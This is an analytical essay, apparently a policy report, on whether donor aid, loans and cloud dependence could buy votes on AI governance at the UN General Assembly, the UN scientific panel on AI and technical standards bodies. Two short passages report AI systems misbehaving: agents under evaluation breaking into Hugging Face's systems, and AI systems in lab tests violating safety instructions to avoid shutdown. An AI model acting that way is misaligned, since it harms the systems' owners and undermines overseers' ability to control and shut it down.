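After two years, the donor can withhold the remaining $30 million of either the instalments or the cloud service. Stopping the cloud service also forces the country to pay to move to another supplier. After five years, the grant gives the donor no leverage, but a country using the cloud service would still face the cost of moving if the service ended, so it would probably pay the supplier's normal price to stay.

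A donor can't take back a data centre's building, but the servers inside wear out and newer chips soon outperform them. The owner also needs spare parts and software updates. If only the original supplier can provide these, the data centre gives that supplier more leverage over the owner than a railway would.

Few companies sell the most important components. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft control more than two-thirds of the global market for cloud services and data storage, according to UN figures cited by Martirosyan. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. A government that lost access to all of these suppliers would struggle to replace them.

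Open models are much harder to withdraw. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that anyone can download Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model with 2.8 trillion parameters, for free. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, although it can stop publishing newer versions. But the model is of little use without computing power. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 2.8 terabytes of memory, or about 15 chips with 192 gigabytes each. A poor country might therefore have its own copy and still depend on a foreign cloud to run it.

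Leverage on paper may also be hard to use. In the example, the country loses $55 million if the donor ends its cloud service after two years. If its government sees only a 1% chance that the donor would do this over a non-binding AI resolution, the expected loss is $550,000. That could still be enough to change a vote nobody at home notices, but it is far less than the full $55 million.

Recipient governments have good reason to doubt threats to cut off cloud services. Companies usually own these services, so a donor government may need export controls or sanctions to cut off access. The company would lose a customer, and other customers may then choose a supplier from a different country. Competition also limits what a donor can demand, because a rival could pay the $25 million cost of moving in return for the business.

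### What recipient governments want

Many governments have their own reasons for accepting these offers. Martirosyan cites a UN figure that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are outside the main international initiatives on AI. Cameroon's minister of posts and telecommunications, Minette Libom Li Likeng, has said that global governance of AI must not marginalise developing countries, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. As a founding member of WAICO, Cameroon can help write the organisation's rules and has a chance of receiving technology.

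Recipients also make requests. In July 2025 the Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution that Tajikistan had initiated on AI in Central Asia, which proposed a regional AI centre in Dushanbe, the Tajik capital. Tajikistan used the UN to seek support for this project a year before it signed the WAICO agreement. Zambia bargained more directly when it abstained in November 2026 and complained about funding. It co-chairs a group with China, belongs to WAICO and owes China money, but it still abstained and asked for something specific.

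WAICO membership does not require governments to agree on every question. *AI at UNGA* (SDGCounting and Kickert, 2026) reports that Brazil, a WAICO founder, was among the countries that urged restraint in AI development at the 2026 General Assembly. Spain, which is not a member, did too. Xi has also called for keeping AI under human control, so Brazil's position is not evidence of Chinese influence or of a clear disagreement with Beijing.

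The offers also meet a real need. Wang and Jiang, research assistants at the Fudan centre, write that many developing countries are short of infrastructure and face high costs to access the technology. On this view, a government that accepts a data centre and later supports a resolution on AI access already wanted computing power before the offer.

A country's real need for AI projects is a good argument against treating every one as a bribe, but it doesn't remove the donor's leverage. A country that badly needs computing power loses more if the donor withdraws it. An offer can begin as ordinary development aid and become a means of pressure years later, once public services depend on it.

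Access also does not guarantee that people benefit. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises a November 2026 brief on AI capacity by the UN's scientific panel. The panel found that AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. It suggested that countries test systems with questions developed by native speakers. Money for such tests would help a country benefit from AI and judge its risks, and a donor could offer it without asking the country to choose between access and safety provisions.

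Researchers at the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance also want developing countries to be able to evaluate models and regulate what they buy, rather than just be listed as signatories. They recommend a multilateral source of finance and contract clauses that prevent dependence on one supplier. Such clauses could require a supplier to hand over data in a standard format or let other companies maintain the equipment. In the cloud example, a clause that cut the cost of switching suppliers from $25 million to $5 million would reduce the loss after five years by $20 million.

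## The UN scientific panel on AI and technical standards

Governments rely on experts for much of what they know about AI, so a donor could also try to influence the UN's scientific panel or the committees that write technical standards. But unlike General Assembly delegates, the panel's 40 members do not represent their countries, and companies employ most of the people who draft standards. Aid or a loan to a government would therefore influence these people only indirectly.

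### How the UN chose the panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, left the choice of members largely to Secretary-General António Guterres. It asked him to run an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 experts, balanced by region and gender, for three-year terms. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve.

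The UN accepted applications for the panel from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to its *FAQ*. About one applicant in 65 was selected. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, the Inquirer reported. Guterres then sent the Assembly a list, which it approved as a whole in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2.

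The members come from 37 countries, and the United States, China and Germany have two each. They serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Eight are African, but several of them work outside Africa. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the Senegalese member as a professor at Princeton and the Nigerian member as a professor at Dalhousie University in Canada. A lender to Senegal's government has no obvious way to influence a professor at Princeton.

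### Nominations and the list

Governments could nominate candidates, and under the resolution Guterres was to give those nominations "due consideration". A government that depends on a donor might put forward someone the donor prefers. But a nomination only added a name to the applications, so the donor's money would have bought a small chance of getting its candidate appointed. Lobbying the Secretary-General's office directly would probably have worked better, and a large contributor to the UN budget can do that itself.

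Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries' bloc at the UN, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have more say over nominations and to give the panel some administrative guidance. He reports that richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. If the bloc had won, buying a nomination would have been worth more.

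The United States objected to the panel's mandate and to what its delegate called "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. The delegate also said Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The complaint about transparency has some basis. The UN published its criteria and the number of applicants, but the FAQ omits how reviewers ranked the candidates and which of the 40 members had a government's backing.

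Ukraine objected to one person, Andrei Neznamov of Russia. The Ukrainian delegate described Neznamov as managing a leading state-owned bank, according to the UN's record of the meeting. The UN's list of members gives a narrower job, managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, which the Russian state controls. Neznamov also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Either bank job could create a conflict of interest, because the Russian state has a say in Neznamov's employment.

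Since the Assembly voted on the whole list, Ukraine could not reject Neznamov without rejecting 39 other people, and it abstained. A vote buyer trying to remove one expert would also have had to defeat the entire list, by turning 58 of the 117 yes votes into no votes.

Panel members have a more direct financial tie to their employers than to aid donors. Four work mainly for American technology companies (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce). Candidates had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. But *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the panel's July 2026 report did not include individual declarations, whereas the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

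In September 2026, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. These ties may not have affected the panel's findings, but they suggest that people worried about outside money should look at technology investors as well as foreign ministries.

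### Who pays for the panel

The Assembly created the panel without giving it a budget. In its resolution, the Assembly told the Secretary-General to provide staff "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. When Guterres presented the list of members (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*), a journalist pointed out that the UN was warning it would run out of money in July, when the panel was due to present its first report. Guterres replied that there would be many ways to find the funding.

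The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) named four donors in its preliminary report: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on the fortune of eBay's founder. The list did not include the United States or China. The secretariat wrote that the panel could not have done its work without the donors.

Tucker and colleagues objected that the report gave no amounts or conditions and did not separate money from in-kind help. They said this was not evidence of capture, but they wanted donors to pay into a common pool so that nobody could link a government's gift to a particular piece of work. Notes beside their article disclose that one of the five, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and that the website that published the article has received Omidyar grants. They asked the panel to make the same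 kind of disclosure.

A panel with four donors is vulnerable if one of them leaves. Outsiders don't know how much each donor gives, so they can't tell whether losing Japan, for example, would cost the panel a tenth of its money or most of it. A government that disliked the panel could also harm it without being a donor, by paying its UN dues late and leaving the UN with fewer staff to lend.

UN agencies also compete for money. Oweke, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that the agencies lobby governments for larger mandates as donations shrink, and that governments therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative help. In practice, nine officials from UN bodies, including two from the ITU and three from UNESCO, served as rapporteurs for the first report. Three editors from the United Nations University answered to the panel on content and to the university on administration.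 This arrangement gives the text some protection, but the people who help write it still depend on institutions that want to work on AI.

### Who chooses the questions

The panel must write one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI, and can add shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, hear the General Assembly's views up to twice a year. Governments can use those meetings to press for the subjects they want covered, and in February 2026 China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

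The panel chose loss of control over AI as the topic of its first brief. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief examined how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that humans could keep control of more capable agents. It published the brief in September, as world leaders gathered in New York.

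The panel's November brief on AI capacity was closer to what China and other developing countries had requested. But the founding resolution had already stressed that the panel's work should help with capacity-building, so pressure isn't needed to explain the choice of subject. A claim of bought influence would need evidence that the panel dropped a subject or softened a finding, and there is no public sign that it did either.

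Tucker and colleagues criticise the panel from the other direction, asking why its first report gave more space to the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems. They think this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, though they don't question those members' integrity. Because the panel had not explained how it ranked its subjects, readers could not tell whether the ranking reflected the evidence or the members' interests. Based on what is publicly known, those interests seem more likely than foreign money to have influenced the panel's choice of questions.

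### Who approves the reports

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, almost four months after its first meeting. Members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report contains statements that governments with large AI industries might have preferred to soften. It warns, for example, that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that in laboratory tests AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. It also estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%.

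Governments could not remove any of this, because neither they nor the UN approve the panel's findings. The panel's members approved the text by "broad consensus", which did not require anyone to endorse every point. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments far more control.

| | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | The members, within a broad mandate | Governments help to set them |
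| Who sets the working rules | The resolution does not specify | A plenary of all member governments |
| Who approves the summary | The members, by broad consensus | Governments, line by line |
| Time for one assessment | One year | Six to seven years |

Scientists write the IPCC's reports and control the evidence in them, but governments must agree on every line of the summary for policymakers. In April 2014, governments meeting in Berlin removed figures that grouped emissions by countries' income level from one summary. The figures stayed in the much longer full report.

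Line-by-line approval would suit a vote buyer because a state that objects to a sentence can hold it up until the others give way. One objection may be enough, and an oil exporter or a large AI producer could ask a friendly government to make it. Influencing the AI panel this way would mean winning over many individuals. If "broad consensus" meant three quarters of the 40 members, a buyer would have to bribe eleven of them personally to keep a sentence out.

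Under the IPCC's procedure, however, a government that has accepted a sentence finds it harder to dismiss the science later. Governments have not accepted anything in the AI panel's reports, and the United States rejects the panel altogether. The panel's findings are therefore harder to influence with money, but governments can also ignore them more easily. Oweke sees this trade-off as the central problem of such bodies, because too much government involvement damages scientific credibility and complete isolation makes the science irrelevant to policy.

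The Assembly may decide whether and how the panel continues when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the UN's digital agreement, in its 2027–28 session. Supporters of government approval could raise it again then. A decision on the panel's future would be open to the same pressures as other Assembly votes.

Governments will start bargaining over AI governance more broadly before then. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Global Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). They must also hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. A donor could press a small state over the wording in these talks without the pressure showing up in any voting record or affecting the panel's scientific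 work.

### How standards pass at the ITU, ISO and IEC

International technical standards are voluntary, but governments copy them into laws and purchasing rules, and companies write them into contracts. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments are also supposed to base technical regulations on any relevant international standards. A standard for testing AI systems could therefore affect companies in countries that had no part in writing it.

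The ITU is the UN agency for telecommunications. Companies, universities and technical groups can join its sectors as members and work with member states. Study groups draft the standards, which the ITU calls Recommendations, and try to approve them by consensus. A single member state can block a text with policy or regulatory implications by opposing it at the approval meeting, but one objector may not be enough to stop a routine technical text.

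The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are independent of the UN. Each country has one national standards body in each organisation, which may be a government agency, as in China, or a private association, as in the United States. A joint committee called SC 42 writes their AI standards, and more than 30 countries participate in it. A final draft passes if it meets two conditions:

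- at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour
- no more than a quarter of all the votes cast are against

Abstentions do not count, and neither do no votes without technical reasons. If 32 participating members vote and nobody else does, a draft passes by 24 to 8 but fails by 23 to 9, so nine countries can stop a standard that 23 support. To block an AI safety standard, a donor would need far fewer allies than in the General Assembly, although each would have to give technical reasons.

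In 2007 and 2008, Microsoft wanted ISO and IEC to approve Office Open XML, the format behind its Word and Excel files, and the resulting fight tested these rules. The committee that now oversees SC 42 handled the ballot.

| | September 2007 | March 2008 | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) | At least two thirds |
| All votes against | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) | No more than a quarter |

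Several small countries became participating members shortly before the first ballot, which resembles the recruitment of new members to the whaling commission. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee offered business partners marketing support if they joined the national committee and voted yes. Microsoft called the offer a mistake. Sweden's standards institute cancelled its vote because one company had voted more than once. Changes to the draft won over some opponents before March 2008, so money and lobbying cannot explain the whole shift. Still, the Swedish offer is one of the clearest documented attempts to reward a standards vote, though it came from a company rather than a government.

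### Who attends and who pays

Drafting a standard takes years of meetings. Companies pay the salaries and travel costs of most of the experts who attend, as well as membership fees for national committees or the ITU. Their engineers often know the technology better than the other delegates, who may accept the engineers' wording because nobody has an alternative. A ministry or university in a poor country may be unable to send anyone.

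Paying for attendance could therefore be a cheap way to gain influence. If, to use invented figures, supporting one expert cost $40,000 a year and a standard took three years, a donor could support one expert from each of nine countries for about $1.1 million. That would be enough votes to block a draft in the example above. The same payment could also serve a good purpose by giving experts from poorer countries a chance to speak. The difference would be whether the donor expected a particular vote in return.

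Aid to a government would be a less direct way to influence votes on technical standards. In many countries, a committee of company engineers and academics decides how the national standards body votes. A finance minister whose government had received a loan would have to persuade or overrule that committee, then find technical reasons for the vote. Influencing the vote is probably easier where the standards body is a government agency.

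State money more often supports a country's own companies. Several Chinese cities and provinces, for example, pay companies that take the lead in writing an international standard. These subsidies bring more Chinese engineers and proposals to the standards committees and may over time change what the committees discuss, but they don't buy anyone's vote.

### Facial recognition and African governments

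In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, from leaked documents, that the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. It also reported that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. Many of these governments lack the staff to write their own standards. The companies could then sell them equipment that already met the ITU standard.

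ZTE and the others supplied the proposals, while Chinese state banks have lent African governments money for networks, data centres and surveillance systems. A government that has bought Chinese cameras has a reason to prefer a standard that fits them, because a different one might force it to replace them. So the loan influences the government's position without anyone attaching a condition.

But the evidence is thin. The newspaper described a general habit of adopting ITU standards, but it did not measure how many African governments adopted a particular facial recognition standard, or whether heavy borrowers from China did so more often. There appears to be no published test of this, or any published estimate of how Chinese or Western finance affects support for a technical standard. A useful study would compare how countries voted in ISO ballots before and after they received loans, because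 the ITU decides by consensus and so has few votes to compare.

The failure of a Chinese proposal at the ITU suggests that finance has limited influence over technical standards. In 2019 Huawei and other Chinese organisations asked the ITU to start work on New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocols. China had by then lent money to dozens of ITU members, but the proposal stalled after Western governments and companies objected. The ITU seeks consensus, so many friendly states could not overcome a determined minority.

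### Elections for the ITU's leaders

Candidates for office at the ITU need votes more directly than the sponsors of a standard do. Member states elect the ITU's leaders by secret ballot every four years, most recently in Doha in November 2026. The American Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, ran unopposed and received 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. In 2022, she beat a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25 to succeed Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer.

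Nele Leosk of Estonia unexpectedly defeated the incumbent, Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe, in the race to lead the Development Bureau, which helps poorer countries build networks (Alexander, 2026, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*). Candidates from Bahrain, Japan and France won the other three posts. The election left no African in the top team and shut Russia out, while the United States and China both won seats on the ITU's governing council and on the board that settles disputes over radio frequencies.

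Alexander, a former American official who managed Washington's withdrawal from oversight of the internet's naming system, sees the result as a victory for democratic countries. That description is generous, because the team includes Bahrain, a monarchy. The result is also weak evidence about whether money buys votes. Chinese finance did not keep Zavazava, a Zimbabwean, in office, but outsiders do not know whether Beijing supported him, and Estonia is far too small a donor to have bought a majority. Even if all 54 African states had voted for Zavazava, their votes would have fallen well short of the 87 needed for a majority of 173.

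A secret ballot hides whether countries voted as they promised, but multiple rounds of voting create another opportunity for bargaining. The election for the ITU's deputy chief in Doha went to a third round, according to The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy’s election heads to third round* (2026), before Adel Darwish of Bahrain won. When a candidate drops out between rounds, rivals can offer that candidate's supporters help in other elections or something of financial value. There is no public evidence that anyone paid for votes in Doha.

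A better-known allegation concerns the 2019 election for head of the Food and Agriculture Organization, another UN agency. Early that year China cancelled about $78 million of Cameroon's debt, and soon afterwards Cameroon's candidate withdrew. China's candidate, Qu Dongyu, won in June with 108 of 191 votes. Buying a withdrawal is less risky than buying a secret vote, because the buyer can see whether the candidate withdrew. But China regularly cancels small interest-free loans to African governments, so the timing could be a coincidence. Qu's margin was also large enough that he might have won even if Cameroon's candidate had stayed in.

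ITU leaders have less power over AI standards than this competition might suggest. The conference in Doha agreed to advance work on AI standards, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. An elected director can organise meetings and direct staff towards a subject, but study groups write the texts and member states can object to them.

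### AI safety standards and who could block them

ISO and IEC published their main AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It covers how an organisation should assign responsibility, assess risks and check its AI systems, but it does not set a level of danger above which a company must not release a model. In 2025 their joint committee was working on more specific documents, including methods for testing AI systems, guidance on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and requirements for AI in safety-critical equipment. Another committee was drafting guidance on protecting AI systems from attack.

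In ISO, the United States and China each have one vote and would need allies to defeat a text. In a ballot of 32 countries, nine could block a full standard, while eleven would be needed to block a technical specification, which requires only a two-thirds majority. The members of WAICO, China's new AI organisation, could block either kind of document if enough of them joined the committee and voted together. In the ITU, the United States or China could block a text with policy implications on its own. A safety standard is therefore easier to block in the ITU than in ISO, and harder to pass with bought support.

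The European Union has asked its standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that companies can use to comply with its AI Act. Topics include risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Only European national bodies vote on the standards, so China could not block them by lending to African governments. But American companies can take part through their European subsidiaries, and a company can slow a draft by raising objections. The work missed its original 2025 deadline.

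Companies probably have more influence than donors over what these standards contain, because they supply most of the experts and test methods. Their influence is also harder to separate from useful advice. An engineer may oppose a demanding test because it would be expensive for an employer or because it doesn't work, and the objection may sound the same either way. State money mainly affects whose experts can attend and which equipment a country already owns when it chooses a standard.

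## Whether AI safety rules would survive bought votes

Nine countries can be enough to block a standard at ISO. Defeating a resolution in the General Assembly usually takes many more, and the number depends on the margin. Russia's AI draft, which passed its committee by 79 votes to 57, would have tied, and so failed, if 11 supporters had voted no or 22 had abstained. Reversing the 117 to 2 vote on the scientific panel's members would have taken 58 switches from yes to no. Defeating the text on AI in nuclear command, which passed by 118 to 9, would have taken 55.

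If a plenary vote is tied, the Assembly's rules call for a second vote within 48 hours and reject the proposal only if that vote is also a tie. Donors on both sides would have up to two days to bargain with a handful of governments for their votes.

### How many votes money could move

Suppose 60 aid-dependent states all support a text, and donor pressure makes each 5, 10 or 20 percentage points more likely to switch to voting no. The last column is calculated as if the governments decide independently.

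| Extra chance that each state switches | Expected switches | Chance of at least 11 switches |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 | About 1 in 6,000 |
| 10 points | 6 | About 3% |
| 20 points | 12 | About 68% |

Russia's draft would probably have failed only in the 20-point case, and no case would have come near the 58 switched votes needed to reject the panel. If the 60 states had abstained instead of voting no, even the 20-point case would almost always have fallen short of the 22 abstentions needed.

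The table also overstates how many votes the donor could switch, because some of the 60 would have opposed the text anyway. In the vote on Russia's draft, 43% of the states that took part voted yes. If the same share of the 60, or 26 states, began as supporters, the expected switches would fall to about 1, 3 and 5. However, governments do not really decide independently, and a dozen votes could move together if a regional bloc changed its common position.

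Published estimates are closer to the 5-point case or something smaller, although none concerns AI and few can be converted to percentage points. In the estimate that is easiest to convert, Durif and colleagues found that an extra $500 million in Chinese loans lowered an African country's agreement with China by about three points. In Carter and Stone's study, democracies backed Washington 12 points more often than other governments on important votes, but that gap doesn't measure the effect of aid. The 20-point case looks more like the shipping vote, where about a fifth of the framework's supporters had moved away from it six months later, for several reasons besides American threats.

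Averages may understate how much a donor could influence the vote on a single text, because the donor can target governments whose support is weak. Mexico voted for Russia's draft but asked for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Global Dialogue, according to EconoTimes. Persuading Mexico to abstain would presumably cost less than persuading Belarus or North Korea, which Kommersant lists as co-sponsors.

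### What a bought result would change

Assembly resolutions on AI are only recommendations. A donor that bought enough votes to defeat one on testing would therefore change little, unless the resolution also created an institution, as the one on the panel did.

Binding rules would probably need a treaty, and a treaty normally binds only the states that ratify it. A government could take money to vote for the text at a conference and then never ratify it, so a donor that wanted the treaty to work would have to pay for ratification too. To make the treaty fail, a donor might only need to keep a few important states out.

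A safety rule could fail in four ways. Opponents could block it, negotiators could weaken its wording before any vote, it could pass without the states that build advanced AI, or it could lose support when the payments stop.

### Blocking a rule

Money alone is unlikely to block a popular safety text in the Assembly, because the margins have been too large. Raising the voting threshold would be a cheaper way to block one. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can decide by simple majority that a category of question requires a two-thirds majority. The United States and its allies used this power in 1961 to make it harder for Beijing to take China's seat.

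Russia's draft received 58% of the votes cast for or against it, so it would have failed under a two-thirds threshold even if no government had changed its position on the content. A government that did not want to vote against AI safety could still vote for a higher threshold. The postponement of the shipping rules similarly gave governments something other than the rules themselves to vote on.

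Rules are easiest to block where one objection is enough, as in the autonomous weapons talks, which work by consensus. Russia weakened a text there without paying anyone. A state with less diplomatic influence might want a donor's protection before objecting alone, so money could matter more in such talks than in the UN General Assembly.

### Weakening the wording

At a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a set of 20 principles that included risk assessments and robust testing, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The United States and China did not sign. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest document at earlier summits.

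At the New Delhi AI summit, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI. It contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* (2026) reports that an American official told the summit that Washington rejected any global governance of AI. The United States signed anyway, which suggests that the declaration required little of it.

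The summits dealt with different subjects, so the comparison is rough, and there is no report that anyone paid for wording at either. But it shows how seeking a large majority can weaken a text, because negotiators who want the United States, China and 84 other countries to support it will tend to drop whatever any of them strongly dislikes.

Money would probably have the most influence at this stage. A donor would need one cooperative government to propose a deletion, preferably one that chairs the talks or speaks for a bloc, and there would be no recorded vote. Chen's finding that Chinese agencies gave more to governments chairing ASEAN or the African Union fits this route better than buying individual votes. To test it, researchers would need successive drafts, which governments rarely publish, along with a record of who asked for each change and figures for what those governments received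 in the same months.

### Passing a rule without the states that build advanced AI

By the UN panel's estimate, a strict rule adopted by every country except the United States and China would cover only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). No donor could change that position with aid. Paying 60 small states to support a safety treaty would increase its majority but leave the most capable models outside it. This failure requires no vote buying, and it looks like the most likely of the four failures for any binding rule adopted soon.

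A rule can still reach companies in countries that reject it. Mills (2026) explains in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* that the EU's AI Act applies to systems used in the EU wherever their makers are based, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide revenue. A group of countries with enough customers could do something similar. But a company can keep a model out of those markets, and rules on sales do less to limit what a laboratory does with an unreleased model.

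### When the payments stop

The Assembly returns to some subjects, such as autonomous weapons, every year, so a buyer would have to keep paying. At an invented price of $5 million a vote, 11 votes would cost $55 million for one session and $550 million for ten. Donors can lose interest quickly. Kuziemko and Werker found that American aid to Security Council members fell most of the way back to its usual level within a year of their leaving the Council.

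Nobody has shown that governments went back to their old positions when the extra aid ended, and there are few cases to study. The shipping talks suggest that some might, since five states that had voted for the delay supported the framework again within seven months. Support can also lapse without any payment, as when the United States voted for the military AI text in 2024 and against it in 2025, after a change of president.

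Implementation is a bigger problem for a binding rule. A government that voted yes in exchange for a loan may have no inspectors, no testing laboratory and no wish to pay for them. A donor that wants the rule to work has to pay for those too, and the money then becomes a side payment for compliance.

### The fund behind the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a clear case of money sustaining an international rule. It gave developing countries ten extra years to stop using ozone-destroying chemicals, but several large ones still saw little reason to join. In 1990 governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both pressed for money.

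The Fund's rules make it hard to use for buying votes on other subjects:

- Every three years an expert panel estimates what developing countries need in order to comply, and all the treaty's members then agree on a total, according to the Multilateral Fund.
- A committee with seven members from richer countries and seven from developing ones approves the projects.
- If that committee has to vote, a decision needs two thirds overall and a majority on each side.

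A donor therefore cannot reward a friend by itself, and recipients cannot vote themselves money without the donors.

The Multilateral Fund's grants are modest. Its *Pioneering environmental change* reports a total of $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, an average of about $31 million per country since 1991, or less than $1 million a year. In 2025 the Fund's committee approved $138 million for 286 projects, according to its *2025* (2025). Almost two fifths of that was for cutting HFCs, which replaced the original chemicals but warm the climate. Governments added HFCs to the treaty in 2016, and the Fund gave poorer countries a reason to accept the new duty.

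The Fund has had trouble with money too. The pandemic delayed talks on the 2021–2023 budget, and governments settled it only in July 2022, more than halfway through the period, according to IISD (2022), a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. They agreed on $540 million, of which $475 million was new. The 2024–2026 budget is the largest ever, at just under $1 billion according to IISD, but it includes only $175.2 million a year in new contributions, or about $526 million in all, according to the decision published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency. New money therefore rose by only 11%, and most of the rest of the budget came from contributions due in the previous period. TEAP's experts published their estimate for the next round, *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), in May 2026.

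Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has been unusually good. Every UN member has ratified it, and countries have phased out almost 99% of the ozone-destroying substances it bans. But in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities tightened enforcement. The treaty's Multilateral Fund had paid China to give up the gas, but the money did not prevent the breach, which was exposed by independent measurements of the atmosphere.

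IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) credits much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its Multilateral Fund. IGSD campaigns on climate and ozone and wanted a large budget for the Fund, but most accounts of the treaty agree that the Fund mattered. It also helped that the treaty restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it, and that a few companies made most of these chemicals and soon had substitutes to sell.

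A similar fund for AI could pay for testing centres, trained staff and systems for reporting incidents. If we assume, for illustration, that each of 100 countries needed $2 million a year, the fund would need $200 million a year, close to what donors now promise the Multilateral Fund. It would help poorer countries check the AI systems they buy and give them a reason to stay in a safety agreement.

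However, the ozone fund paid countries that would otherwise have lost by joining. The countries that would lose by joining an AI agreement are mainly the United States and China, which do not need the money. An AI fund could hold a coalition of other states together, but it could not bring in the two that matter most. It would be more useful if a safety rule did real harm to developing countries, for example by restricting the free models that many of them can download.

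### The 1995 decision on nuclear weapons

The 1995 vote on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty was worth buying because a simple majority could decide for all members. The treaty, which bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons, entered into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and it required a conference to then decide whether it should continue indefinitely or for fixed periods. With 178 members, 90 votes were enough.

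The United States and other nuclear powers campaigned for more than a year for an indefinite extension. Many developing countries preferred fixed periods, which would have let them demand progress on disarmament at each renewal. Venezuela's ambassador, Adolfo Taylhardat, had argued for 25 years and resigned when his government changed its position. Other delegates attributed the change to American pressure. Mexico, usually a leading critic of the nuclear powers, proposed a text that accepted indefinite extension alongside steps towards disarmament. Three months earlier it had agreed to a financial rescue that included $20 billion from the United States. As with Argentina's currency swap in 2025, the timing is suggestive but does not show what Mexico would have done without the money.

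Canada then presented a proposal for indefinite extension with more than 100 sponsors, enough to keep a majority even if about a dozen had deserted. Indonesia and ten other states proposed rolling periods of 25 years. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, avoided a vote by putting the extension through in a package with stronger review meetings and a set of disarmament principles that South Africa had promoted. To address the Arab states' objection that Israel was outside the treaty, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution in favour of a Middle East without nuclear weapons.

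Promises about policy probably did more than money to produce this result, but governments kept them poorly. Negotiators finished a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, as the package had promised, but it has never entered into force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not. The Middle East still has no nuclear-free zone, and a dispute over it kept the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2015 review conference from reaching agreement.

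The 1995 extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still survived. Because it was permanent, its supporters never had to win the vote again. A government that felt cheated could only complain or withdraw, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003. Most members also wanted the treaty for their own security, regardless of any aid.

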